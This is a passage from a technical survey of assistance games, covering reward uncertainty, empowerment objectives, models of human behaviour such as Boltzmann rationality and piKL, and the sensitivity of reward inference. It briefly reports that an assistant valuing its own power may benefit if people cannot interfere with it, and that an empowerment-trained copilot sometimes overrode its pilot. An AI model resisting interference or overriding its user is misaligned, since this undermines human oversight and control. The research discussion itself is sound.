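where $\tilde{\phi}$ gives the feature totals that a robot would collect on average if it pursued $\tilde{w}$ in the designer's test environment, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights.

Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. The designer prefers it to stay off the grass and writes a reward to match. The designer's test map has no lava, so the reward doesn't assign lava a sensible value, but the map where the robot is eventually used is 5% lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

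No route on the designer's map crosses lava, so the formula multiplies the lava weight by zero, and the stated reward is equally likely whether the designer hates lava or loves it. The distribution narrows for dirt and grass, which the designer had considered, but keeps its original width for lava.

A robot that maximized its average reward under this distribution would lose the benefit of the uncertainty because it would use only the mean, like the robot with the paperclips and staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of weights. It then avoided the lava in simple versions of the task and in a harder version where it had only 50 sensor readings for each patch of ground and no feature for lava. The method struggled more when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

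Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better use of the uncertainty. An assistance game could allow the robot to ask them. If the simulator drew $\theta$ from the derived distribution in each training episode, the assistant would often meet people who hated lava and sometimes people who didn't mind it, so it would have a reason to ask before crossing.

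Several stated rewards can narrow the distribution further. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward.

The method still needs a prior over the true weights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) places few restrictions on the set of true rewards, which can differ from the set a designer might write, but it requires a prior and a feasible way to update it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against expecting good results unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. A stated reward can therefore narrow a broad prior, but it cannot add probability to a reward the prior rules out. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it involves solving a planning problem for each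 reward the designer might have written. The 2017 experiments used simulated designers.

### Acting before the person has said anything

At the start of an episode, the assistant can rely only on the prior. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study delayed-specification games, in which the person reveals the whole reward function at some random step and the assistant can learn nothing about it until then. They compare the assistant's situation to that of an empty restaurant preparing for a range of likely customers, and to that of a driver waiting where it will be quick to pick up the next passenger.

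After the reveal the assistant just pursues the known reward. Before it, the assistant has to balance doing well on average now against being in a good position later. If the chance of a reveal is the same at every step, $p$, the best behaviour beforehand is to maximize

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[R_\theta(s)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[V^*_\theta(s)\right],$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The first expectation is the average reward of being in state $s$. In the second, $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the most that an assistant who knew $\theta$ could expect to earn from $s$ onwards. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve.

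Suppose a driver can wait in a pleasant side street, worth 0.2 per step, or outside the station, worth nothing. At each step, a passenger names a destination with probability $p$, and the rest of the trip is then worth 3 on average from the side street and 5 from the station. The driver should wait at the station if $5p$ is greater than $0.2(1-p) + 3p$, which means $p$ is above about 0.09, or one passenger every eleven steps. If passengers are rarer than that, the side street is better.

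Everything the assistant does before the reveal depends on two averages over the prior, and no evidence can correct them until then. Turner and colleagues also point out that an assistant that values its own ability to pursue many goals may do better if people cannot interfere with it. Their model leaves out this danger because the assistant cannot affect when the reveal happens and so cannot avoid the instruction.

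If the average reward is the same in every state, the first term makes no difference, and the assistant should put itself where it could serve as many goals as possible. A related idea is to put the person in a position to achieve many goals instead.

### Rewarding what the person can achieve

Some researchers drop $\theta$ and reward the assistant for the person's empowerment. This is usually measured as the mutual information between the person's actions and later states of the world, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about those states. If a person is equally likely to step in any of four directions and each step leads to a different square, the measure is two bits. It is zero if blocks stop the person from moving in any direction.

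*AvE* illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so the robot only needs to open one door to each place the person can reach. In the grid test where goal inference often failed, an assistant that maximized empowerment freed the person every time, because it did not rely on a set of possible goals that could be wrong. But the person took longer, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 2.6 when the assistant chose correctly between two known goals.

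The same researchers tested a version of the method on 20 people, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. The success rate was 17% with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also earned an empowerment bonus for keeping the craft controllable. Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, which they could not see, so the study provides little evidence about using empowerment alone. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

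*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) makes the approach practical in larger worlds by training networks to estimate how much the person's current action changes the future. In all three kitchens tested in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated human, the assistant beat one that moved at random, by 72 to 59, 8.4 to 6.0 and 91 to 69. It also beat an assistant that inferred rewards. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

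They also prove that, under certain conditions, high empowerment guarantees the person some minimum average reward. The conditions include a long horizon, a person who acts approximately rationally, and a world where every state is reachable. The proof also assumes that all reward functions are equally likely, so the guarantee still depends on a reward prior. This prior is flat, like a Minecraft prior in which jumbles of blocks are as common as houses. People's actual goals can conflict with keeping options open. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child, and an assistant shouldn't obstruct that decision just to preserve those choices.

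In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to code completion. They reasoned that people have little influence while they type predictable code, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the person has a real decision to make. To make training examples, they cut programs off at random points and kept the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability.

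In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The programmers accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. All the experiments used competitive programming problems, and ordinary software may be harder to predict. This assistant never has to represent the programmer's goal, but it relies on a language model's predictions of what people usually write next. Those predictions partly serve as a prior, so someone with an unusual plan will probably get less help.

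Another weakness is that helping one person can take influence away from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated bystander into small grid worlds where an assistant maximized the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. This was a side effect of moving obstacles out of the user's way, as the assistant's reward did not include the bystander's empowerment. An assistance game has the same problem if $\theta$ describes only what the user wants.

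Dropping $\theta$ from the assistant's reward also doesn't always remove the need to understand people. The measure of human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) requires a model of how people would behave given each goal they might have, although the AI system doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal.

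## Building the human model

The human model affects which situations the assistant practises in and how it learns to interpret people's behaviour. A designer can write the model as a formula, train it by reinforcement learning, copy it from recordings of real people, or combine recordings with planning. These methods differ mainly in how much they rely on data and how much they rely on the assumption that people pursue their goals sensibly.

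### People who make random mistakes

The simplest model is a person who always takes the best action for $\theta$. It is too brittle, because a single slip would rule out the person's real goal for good. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the most popular random model in work on inferring rewards:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\right)}.$$

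Here $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the total reward that a person with goal $\theta$ can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. The probability of each action depends only on differences in value between actions. If one action is worth 1 less than another, the person is $e^\beta$ times less likely to take it, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

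The parameter $\beta$ also controls how much the assistant learns from each action. In the wall example, the assistant starts with a 20% belief that the person wants the wall three blocks high instead of four. Suppose the person can either break the top block or place a block elsewhere that both plans call for. Counting only the immediate reward, placing the block is worth 1 in either case, while breaking the top block is worth 1 to someone who wants three blocks and −1 to someone who wants four. Someone who wants three blocks breaks the top one half the time whatever $\beta$ is, and someone who wants four breaks it with probability $1/(1 + e^{2\beta})$.

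| $\beta$ | Chance of a break if the person wants four blocks | Belief in three blocks after a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.005% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives almost the same numbers as the earlier guesses of 0.5 and 0.02. If real people slip as often as in the second row but the designer has set $\beta$ to 5, a single slip makes the assistant almost certain of the wrong plan. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting $\beta$ too high is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from people's behaviour helps avoid this.

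A Boltzmann model needs little or no human data, but it needs a reward function for every $\theta$ and a way to compute $Q$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews the theoretical arguments for the model, one of which is that people have to spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper itself argues that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best action.

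People tend to repeat their mistakes, but the noise in a Boltzmann model doesn't account for this. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days running. A Boltzmann model given the person's preference for a short walk still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

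Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential to whole policies, $P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. Observing four mornings on route A now raises the probability of every policy that favours route A. They tested both versions on recordings of people playing a cooking game, where the reward was known. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The policy version was nearly as accurate as a model trained on human recordings, although it used no recordings in advance and adapted only to the game in progress.

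In a world as large as Minecraft, nobody can work out $Q$ for every action, so designers train a network by reinforcement learning to act as the human. The network takes $\theta$ as input, receives the reward, and learns to reach the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues made two such models by training them to build houses alone, without recordings of real players. They trained one with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and added a bonus for acting randomly, which made the model approximately Boltzmann-rational. They trained the other with AlphaZero, which combines a network with look-ahead search.

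### The case for using recordings

Training against an idealized player works well in competitive games because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that when the players share a reward, a partner who plays worse than expected hurts both of them. In their illustration, an AI agent chooses the branch where good play by both sides would earn 8. The human makes a mistake, and the pair gets 1, the worst result in the game.

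To see how much this matters, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. Then they used behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, to train a network to predict a person's next action from the current situation. They held this clone fixed and trained an agent with PPO to cook alongside it.

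Because the clones were trained on so little data, some got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook. The researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in one place. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also reports that clones trained on limited data tend to stall.

The agents trained with clones still did better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. In a study with 60 participants, they earned more in three of the five kitchens. In the other two, where the clone was a poor model of people, they earned about as much as the best alternative. The overall difference was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people hardly tried to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over self-trained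 agents narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' habits explain some of the gap. In one kitchen, the self-trained agents used only the upper pot. When a person started to fill the lower pot, their agent partner stood waiting for soup from the upper one. An agent trained with the clone used either pot, depending on the situation.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the clone helped only because its randomness showed the agent more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work has made it more plausible. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied population of self-trained partners, including versions saved partway through training. It scored higher with real people than agents trained with clones did. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that most failures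 with new partners in Overcooked come from situations missing from the training, and conclude that the game is a poor test of coordination.

Results from the card game Hanabi suggest that the value of recordings depends on how many there are. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, so they must give hints their partners will understand. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) paired agents with simulated human players in the two-player game, which has a maximum score of 25. An agent trained with a clone built from 1,858 released games averaged 19.4. One trained without any human data averaged 21.0, and one trained with a clone built from the full collection of about 101,000 games averaged 22.6. This last agent had an advantage because the simulated players came from the same collection.

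These experiments test only part of the assistance problem. In the 2019 study, both cooks always know they are making onion soup, so the agent never has to work out a goal. When $\theta$ is hidden from the assistant, it needs a partner whose actions depend on $\theta$ in roughly the way a person's do. Showing the assistant more situations will not by itself teach it what a broken block means. Laidlaw and Dragan similarly criticize training with varied populations because it does not provide an explicit model for predicting people or inferring what they want.

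### Combining imitation with search

Clones tend to be worse at a task than the people they copy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, note this for chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. One reason is that small errors compound. A wrong move puts the clone in a situation that is rarer in the recordings, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

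A method called piKL gives the clone some foresight. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, describe a player who wants reward but pays a price for departing from what the clone would do. If $\tau$ stands for the clone's policy, the player chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s, a)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

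where the second term, the KL divergence, measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the price. For a single decision with known values, the solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tau(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(Q(s, a)/\lambda\right).$$

If the clone assigns every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. So piKL can be seen as Boltzmann rationality that starts from human habits instead of from equal probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clone stands still with probability 0.7, places a correct block with probability 0.2 and places a wrong one with probability 0.1, and that these actions are worth 0, 1 and −1. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of placing the correct block rises to 42% and that of placing the wrong one falls to 3%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the correct block reaches 94% and standing still falls to 6%.

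In practice the values are unknown, and a program estimates them by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and spends more trials on the promising ones. At each point in a trial, the search takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s, a) + c_{\text{PUCT}}\; \tau(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s, a)}.$$

$N(s)$ is the number of earlier trials that took some action from this state, and $N(s, a)$ is the number that took action $a$. The second term is a bonus for actions that the clone considers likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them. The player's final policy follows how often the search tried each action. The setting $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ therefore does the work of $\lambda$: if it is very large, the player behaves like the clone, and as it approaches zero, the player just pursues reward. (The search implicitly measures the divergence in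 the opposite direction from the formula above, which Jacob and colleagues did not find to be critical.)

Search can make a model better at predicting human moves. A model trained to imitate strong amateur chess players predicted their moves 53.2% of the time. Adding search with $c_{\text{PUCT}} = 2$ raised this to 54.3%, while $c_{\text{PUCT}} = 0.5$ lowered it to 52.4%. The best value of $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ was lower for stronger players, perhaps because they plan further ahead.

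Dizdarević and colleagues obtained a similar combination without search during play. They cloned human Hanabi players, then improved the clones by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for drifting away from the original. Before this extra training, their two clones for the two-player game scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. Afterward, they scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. But their accuracy at predicting real players' moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points.

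### Eight models of Minecraft players

Laidlaw and colleagues compared all these approaches in their building game. For data, they recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses from a plan shown as a transparent blueprint. In half the episodes the builder worked alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. The two could watch each other work but had no other way to communicate.

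The researchers trained one clone on the solo episodes, one on the episodes with a helper, and one on all 18. To get more training data from the recordings, they randomly swapped block types, so that a stone house with a wooden roof could also serve as a wooden house with a stone roof. They then added search to each clone to make three piKL models. Including the PPO and AlphaZero builders, they had eight human models.

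They scored the models' predictions by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. They tested the clones and piKL models on episodes held out from training. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its progress with the human subjects' progress.

| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
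|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, helper episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, helper episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
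| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%, which is good for a game with more than 20,000 actions. The AlphaZero figure corresponds to about one in a thousand, and the PPO figure to about one in 200,000. A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, which is better than the PPO model. The PPO model can score this badly because it is so confident that it gives some actions almost no probability, and the average cross-entropy rises sharply each time a person takes one of them.

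Both models also build far too fast. They nearly finish the house in five minutes, while real people build less than half of it. The clones predict single actions best, but they build too slowly because small errors accumulate. The best clone completes only 71% of the house in the time people take to complete 95%. The piKL models predict slightly less well than the clones but build at close to a human pace.

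Some of that closeness comes from tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ on the model trained with all the episodes:

| $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ | Cross-entropy, person alone | House built after 3 minutes | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 39% | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 21% | 65% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

They chose a setting of 30 because it predicted people fairly well and matched their speed, so the match in speed is not independent evidence that the model is right. But it shows that a single setting can come close on both measures, which neither pure reward-seeking nor pure imitation did.

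piKL's search never tries most of the available actions, so its policy gives them zero probability. If a real person took one of these actions, the cross-entropy would be infinite, and a belief update would give the person's true goal zero probability. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced the search's policy with an approximation of what it would become after infinitely many trials, which gives every action some probability. Their simulated person also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It reacts to what the assistant has already built, but it never leaves a wall unfinished expecting the assistant to finish it.

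### Which model trains the best assistant

The designer wants a human model that trains a helpful assistant, and neither prediction nor speed measures this directly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used their algorithm, AssistanceZero, to train an assistant with each of the eight models, then tested every assistant with all eight models for 100 episodes per pairing. They recorded how much of the house each pair completed and how many blocks the simulated person had to place or break.

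In most pairings, the assistant reduced the person's work without leaving the house less complete. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues see this as evidence against treating people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The PPO and AlphaZero assistants probably did worst because they trained with near-perfect builders, so they had little practice with the slow, roundabout behaviour of the other models and learned to treat every detail of a partner's actions as informative.

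The clone of all 18 episodes had the lowest cross-entropy, but the piKL models produced better assistants, so the best predictor need not be the best training partner. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts human actions in situations that real people have reached. In training, the simulated person has to act for up to 1,500 steps in situations that it and the assistant have created. If a clone goes wrong early in the episode, the assistant may learn little from it about how people finish a roof.

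The test favours piKL somewhat, because three of the eight partners were piKL models and three more were the clones they were made from. Only an assistant trained with the piKL model of all 18 episodes worked with real people, so nobody has checked the ranking with real players. The finding that reward-only models make poor training partners is better supported, since it agrees with their poor predictions of real players and with the Overcooked results.

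The comparison also suggests that, with so few recordings, the amount of data matters more than how closely it matches the conditions of use. The clone trained on both the nine helper episodes and the nine solo episodes predicted people who have a helper better than the clone trained on the helper episodes alone (1.99 versus 2.06).

### Why memory helps

The human policy in the theory, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, depends only on the current state and the goal. This restriction doesn't matter if the human is optimal, because the game always has an optimal human policy of that form. Real players' actions depend on more than the state and the goal. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory from their best clone, its cross-entropy on solo play rose from 1.89 to 2.13. When they kept the memory but removed the person's previous action from the network's inputs, it rose to 2.40.

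This is partly because people are usually partway through a task. Someone who has just placed two blocks along the left wall will probably place a third, but someone now working on the roof could equally well have built the same half-finished house.

Memory also lets a model take account of who is playing. Suppose that half of all players build walls row by row and half build them column by column, and that each player keeps to their habit nine times in ten. A model without memory has to predict 50% for a row-wise move every time. A model with memory also starts at 50%, but after one row-wise move the player is 90% likely to be a row builder, so the chance that the next move is row-wise is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two such moves it is 89%. In general, if $\pi_k$ is the policy of the $k$-th kind of person, the prediction is

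$$p(a_t^H \mid h_t, \theta) = \sum_k P(k \mid h_t, \theta)\, \pi_k(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta),$$

in which the weights $P(k \mid h_t, \theta)$ come from Bayes' rule. A network trained to predict the next action can learn to approximate this sum without anyone telling it what kinds of people there are. This is also the remedy for the walker on route A, whose past choices say a lot about the next one.

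The assistant's training includes this mixture too. The simulated person draws its first few actions at random, and the network then takes those actions as input. If they happen to build in rows, the network will mostly continue in rows. Each episode therefore pairs the assistant with something like a different individual, and a single set of network weights can represent both slow and fast players. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) creates such variety deliberately by drawing piKL's $\lambda$ from a range of values to represent players of different skill.

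However, a model can only mix the kinds of people in its training data, and five players, four of whom had played Minecraft before, are a small sample. There is also little evidence so far that assistants use this variety well. When Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents with their distribution over policies, agents with memory of their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those without. Laidlaw and Dragan suspected that the agents with memory were harder to train.

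## When the human model is wrong

The cake-and-pie assistant learned to ask its one question and follow the reply, which earned 0.7 on average with simulated people whose replies were right 90% of the time. Suppose real people, perhaps because they answer in a hurry, are right only 60% of the time. The assistant then makes the right dish 60% of the time and earns 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average, less than the 0.4 it would have earned if it had never asked.

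Two thirds of the loss comes from cases where the person says "pie". After that reply, the assistant puts the probability that the person wants pie at 79%, but with replies this unreliable it should be 0.18/0.46, or 39%. The assistant therefore makes pie when cake is still the better guess. This mistake adds 0.2 to the average loss, and asking the useless question adds the other 0.1.

Smaller errors do less damage. Asking is worthwhile as long as replies are right at least 75% of the time, so the wrong model does no harm until accuracy falls below that. Each percentage point below 75% lowers the reward by another 0.02. Underestimating the human's accuracy can do just as much damage. An assistant trained for replies that are right 60% of the time never asks, so it earns 0.4 instead of 0.7 if real replies are right 90% of the time.

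### What the logs can reveal

The score of 0.1 doesn't appear in the logs, because a real kitchen has no simulator to compute it. The designer sees only replies and dishes. "Pie" made up 34% of replies in training and 46% in use. In 100 conversations, that is 12 more "pie" replies than expected, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5.

From this the designer can tell that something is wrong, but not what. If replies were right 90% of the time after all, but only 55% of people wanted cake, 46% of replies would also be "pie". The assistant would then still be earning 0.7 and should keep asking, whereas it should stop if replies are right 60% of the time.

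Asking some people the same question twice would help tell these cases apart. If mistakes are independent, two replies from the same person agree 82% of the time when each is 90% reliable, and 52% of the time when each is 60% reliable. But someone who misunderstood the question might give the same wrong answer twice and look reliable.

Records of outcomes are better evidence. If people send back the wrong dish, the designer can compare the assistant's confidence with how often that happens. Its beliefs imply that it is right about 88% of the time, but people return 40% of the dishes. An assistant that wrongly expects replies to be useless is harder to detect because it never asks, so its logs contain no replies to check.

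### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Asking twice still leaves one ambiguity. Perhaps 70% of people want cake and 90% of replies are right, or perhaps 30% want cake and 90% of replies are wrong. Any set of replies has the same probability in both cases, however many questions the assistant asks.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

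For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The simplest one ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Observing more behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the observer learns what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) is at least half its maximum possible value under some reward function.

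A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that this favours absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just lists what they do.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and pursues it perfectly.
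- The person gets a penalty for doing whatever they do, and always picks the worst action.

Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour also describes it, so none can be much shorter than the behaviour's shortest description. These three are only a few lines longer than that. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, from qualitative arguments, that a sensible explanation must be much longer, because it must also specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. They do prove, however, that simplicity cannot distinguish an explanation from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes hardly any extra code.

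They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think, given the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but each explains the call when paired with the matching belief. Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head might be able to tell which explanation is right.

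People do judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. In the cake-and-pie example, the weak assumption that replies are right more often than not is enough. If pairs of replies agree 52% of the time and mistakes are independent, replies must be right 60% of the time. The share of "pie" replies then implies that 70% of people want cake.

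Boltzmann rationality is a much stronger assumption of this kind. Another option is to assign the goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they gave their Minecraft players a blueprint. The reward is then known, so recordings of the players show how people act on it. This still assumes that the players tried to build the house and would make similar mistakes when building one of their own.

### How much a small error matters

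No human model will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for an observer who estimates $\theta$ as the value that makes a person's recorded actions most probable.

In the worst case, a human model that is almost exactly right can still give a very wrong estimate of the reward parameter $\theta$. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and for every $\theta$, but for whom the estimate has a large error. The squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two values of $\theta$.

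Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low numbers, and someone with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high ones. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if $\theta$ is below 0.001 they wildly overvalue a tiny interval around the number 1. Such a person picks 1, and the observer concludes that $\theta$ is near 1 when it is near 0. Because the interval is narrow, the exception barely changes the average difference between the person and the model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the bias has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded.

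They also prove a more hopeful result. If $\theta^*$ is the true value, $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, $\pi_H$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s, \theta^*)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side averages the KL divergence between person and model over the states that the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, must have a single peak and curve downwards everywhere by at least $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as $\theta$ rises cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation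 task that violates this condition. Moving up is the best choice when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so seeing someone move up suggests two separate ranges of $\theta$.

Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for a person who undervalues later rewards. The limit depends on the person's real discount factor and the assumed one. In one of their grid worlds, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the limit is 1,200 when the real factor is 0.9, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful.

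The experiments are more informative about ordinary biases. In the grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a distant goal worth $\theta$, with lava in between. Some underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft game, $\theta$ was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In all the tests, small differences between the simulated person and the model led to small errors in the estimate of $\theta$.

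Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the spacecraft game and trained a clone on the combined recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to the clone, the error in the pad's estimated position shrank. The error had to be small at the end, when the model and the clone were identical, so the useful finding is that it didn't jump before then. Pooling the recordings hid differences between players, and each task had only one unknown number.

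Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the person's assumed beliefs about how the world works, can lead to a very different inferred reward. They measure that difference with a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Numerical distance would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

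Many rewards produce the same behaviour. For example, one can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it, so that the two cancel over time. They cancel exactly only if the discount factor is right. If it is slightly wrong, a small fraction of the bonus remains, and if the bonus is large enough, that fraction outweighs the real reward.

This argument requires a very wide set of possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set might avoid the problem. An assistance game with two dishes, for example, does not allow enormous bonuses that cancel out. But a narrower set may exclude what the person really wants.

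They also show that a Boltzmann model with the wrong $\beta$ still ranks policies correctly, because changing $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. This result assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy, so the wrong $\beta$ can still mislead an assistant that has seen only one broken block. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a model of perfectly optimal people is not robust to any misspecification, which is another reason to allow for mistakes.

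The kinds of mistakes the model allows for also matter. In simulations, *Human irrationality* found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person, who could look only a few steps ahead, went to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one further away. Under a Boltzmann model, this choice implied that the two rewards were about equally good.

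For an assistant, the error in $\theta$ matters only if it changes what the assistant does. Laidlaw and colleagues' cross-tests, in which assistants helped in most pairings, come closer to measuring this effect. But the harm can last if the assistant's mistakes also affect what the person learns.

### A person who is still learning what they like

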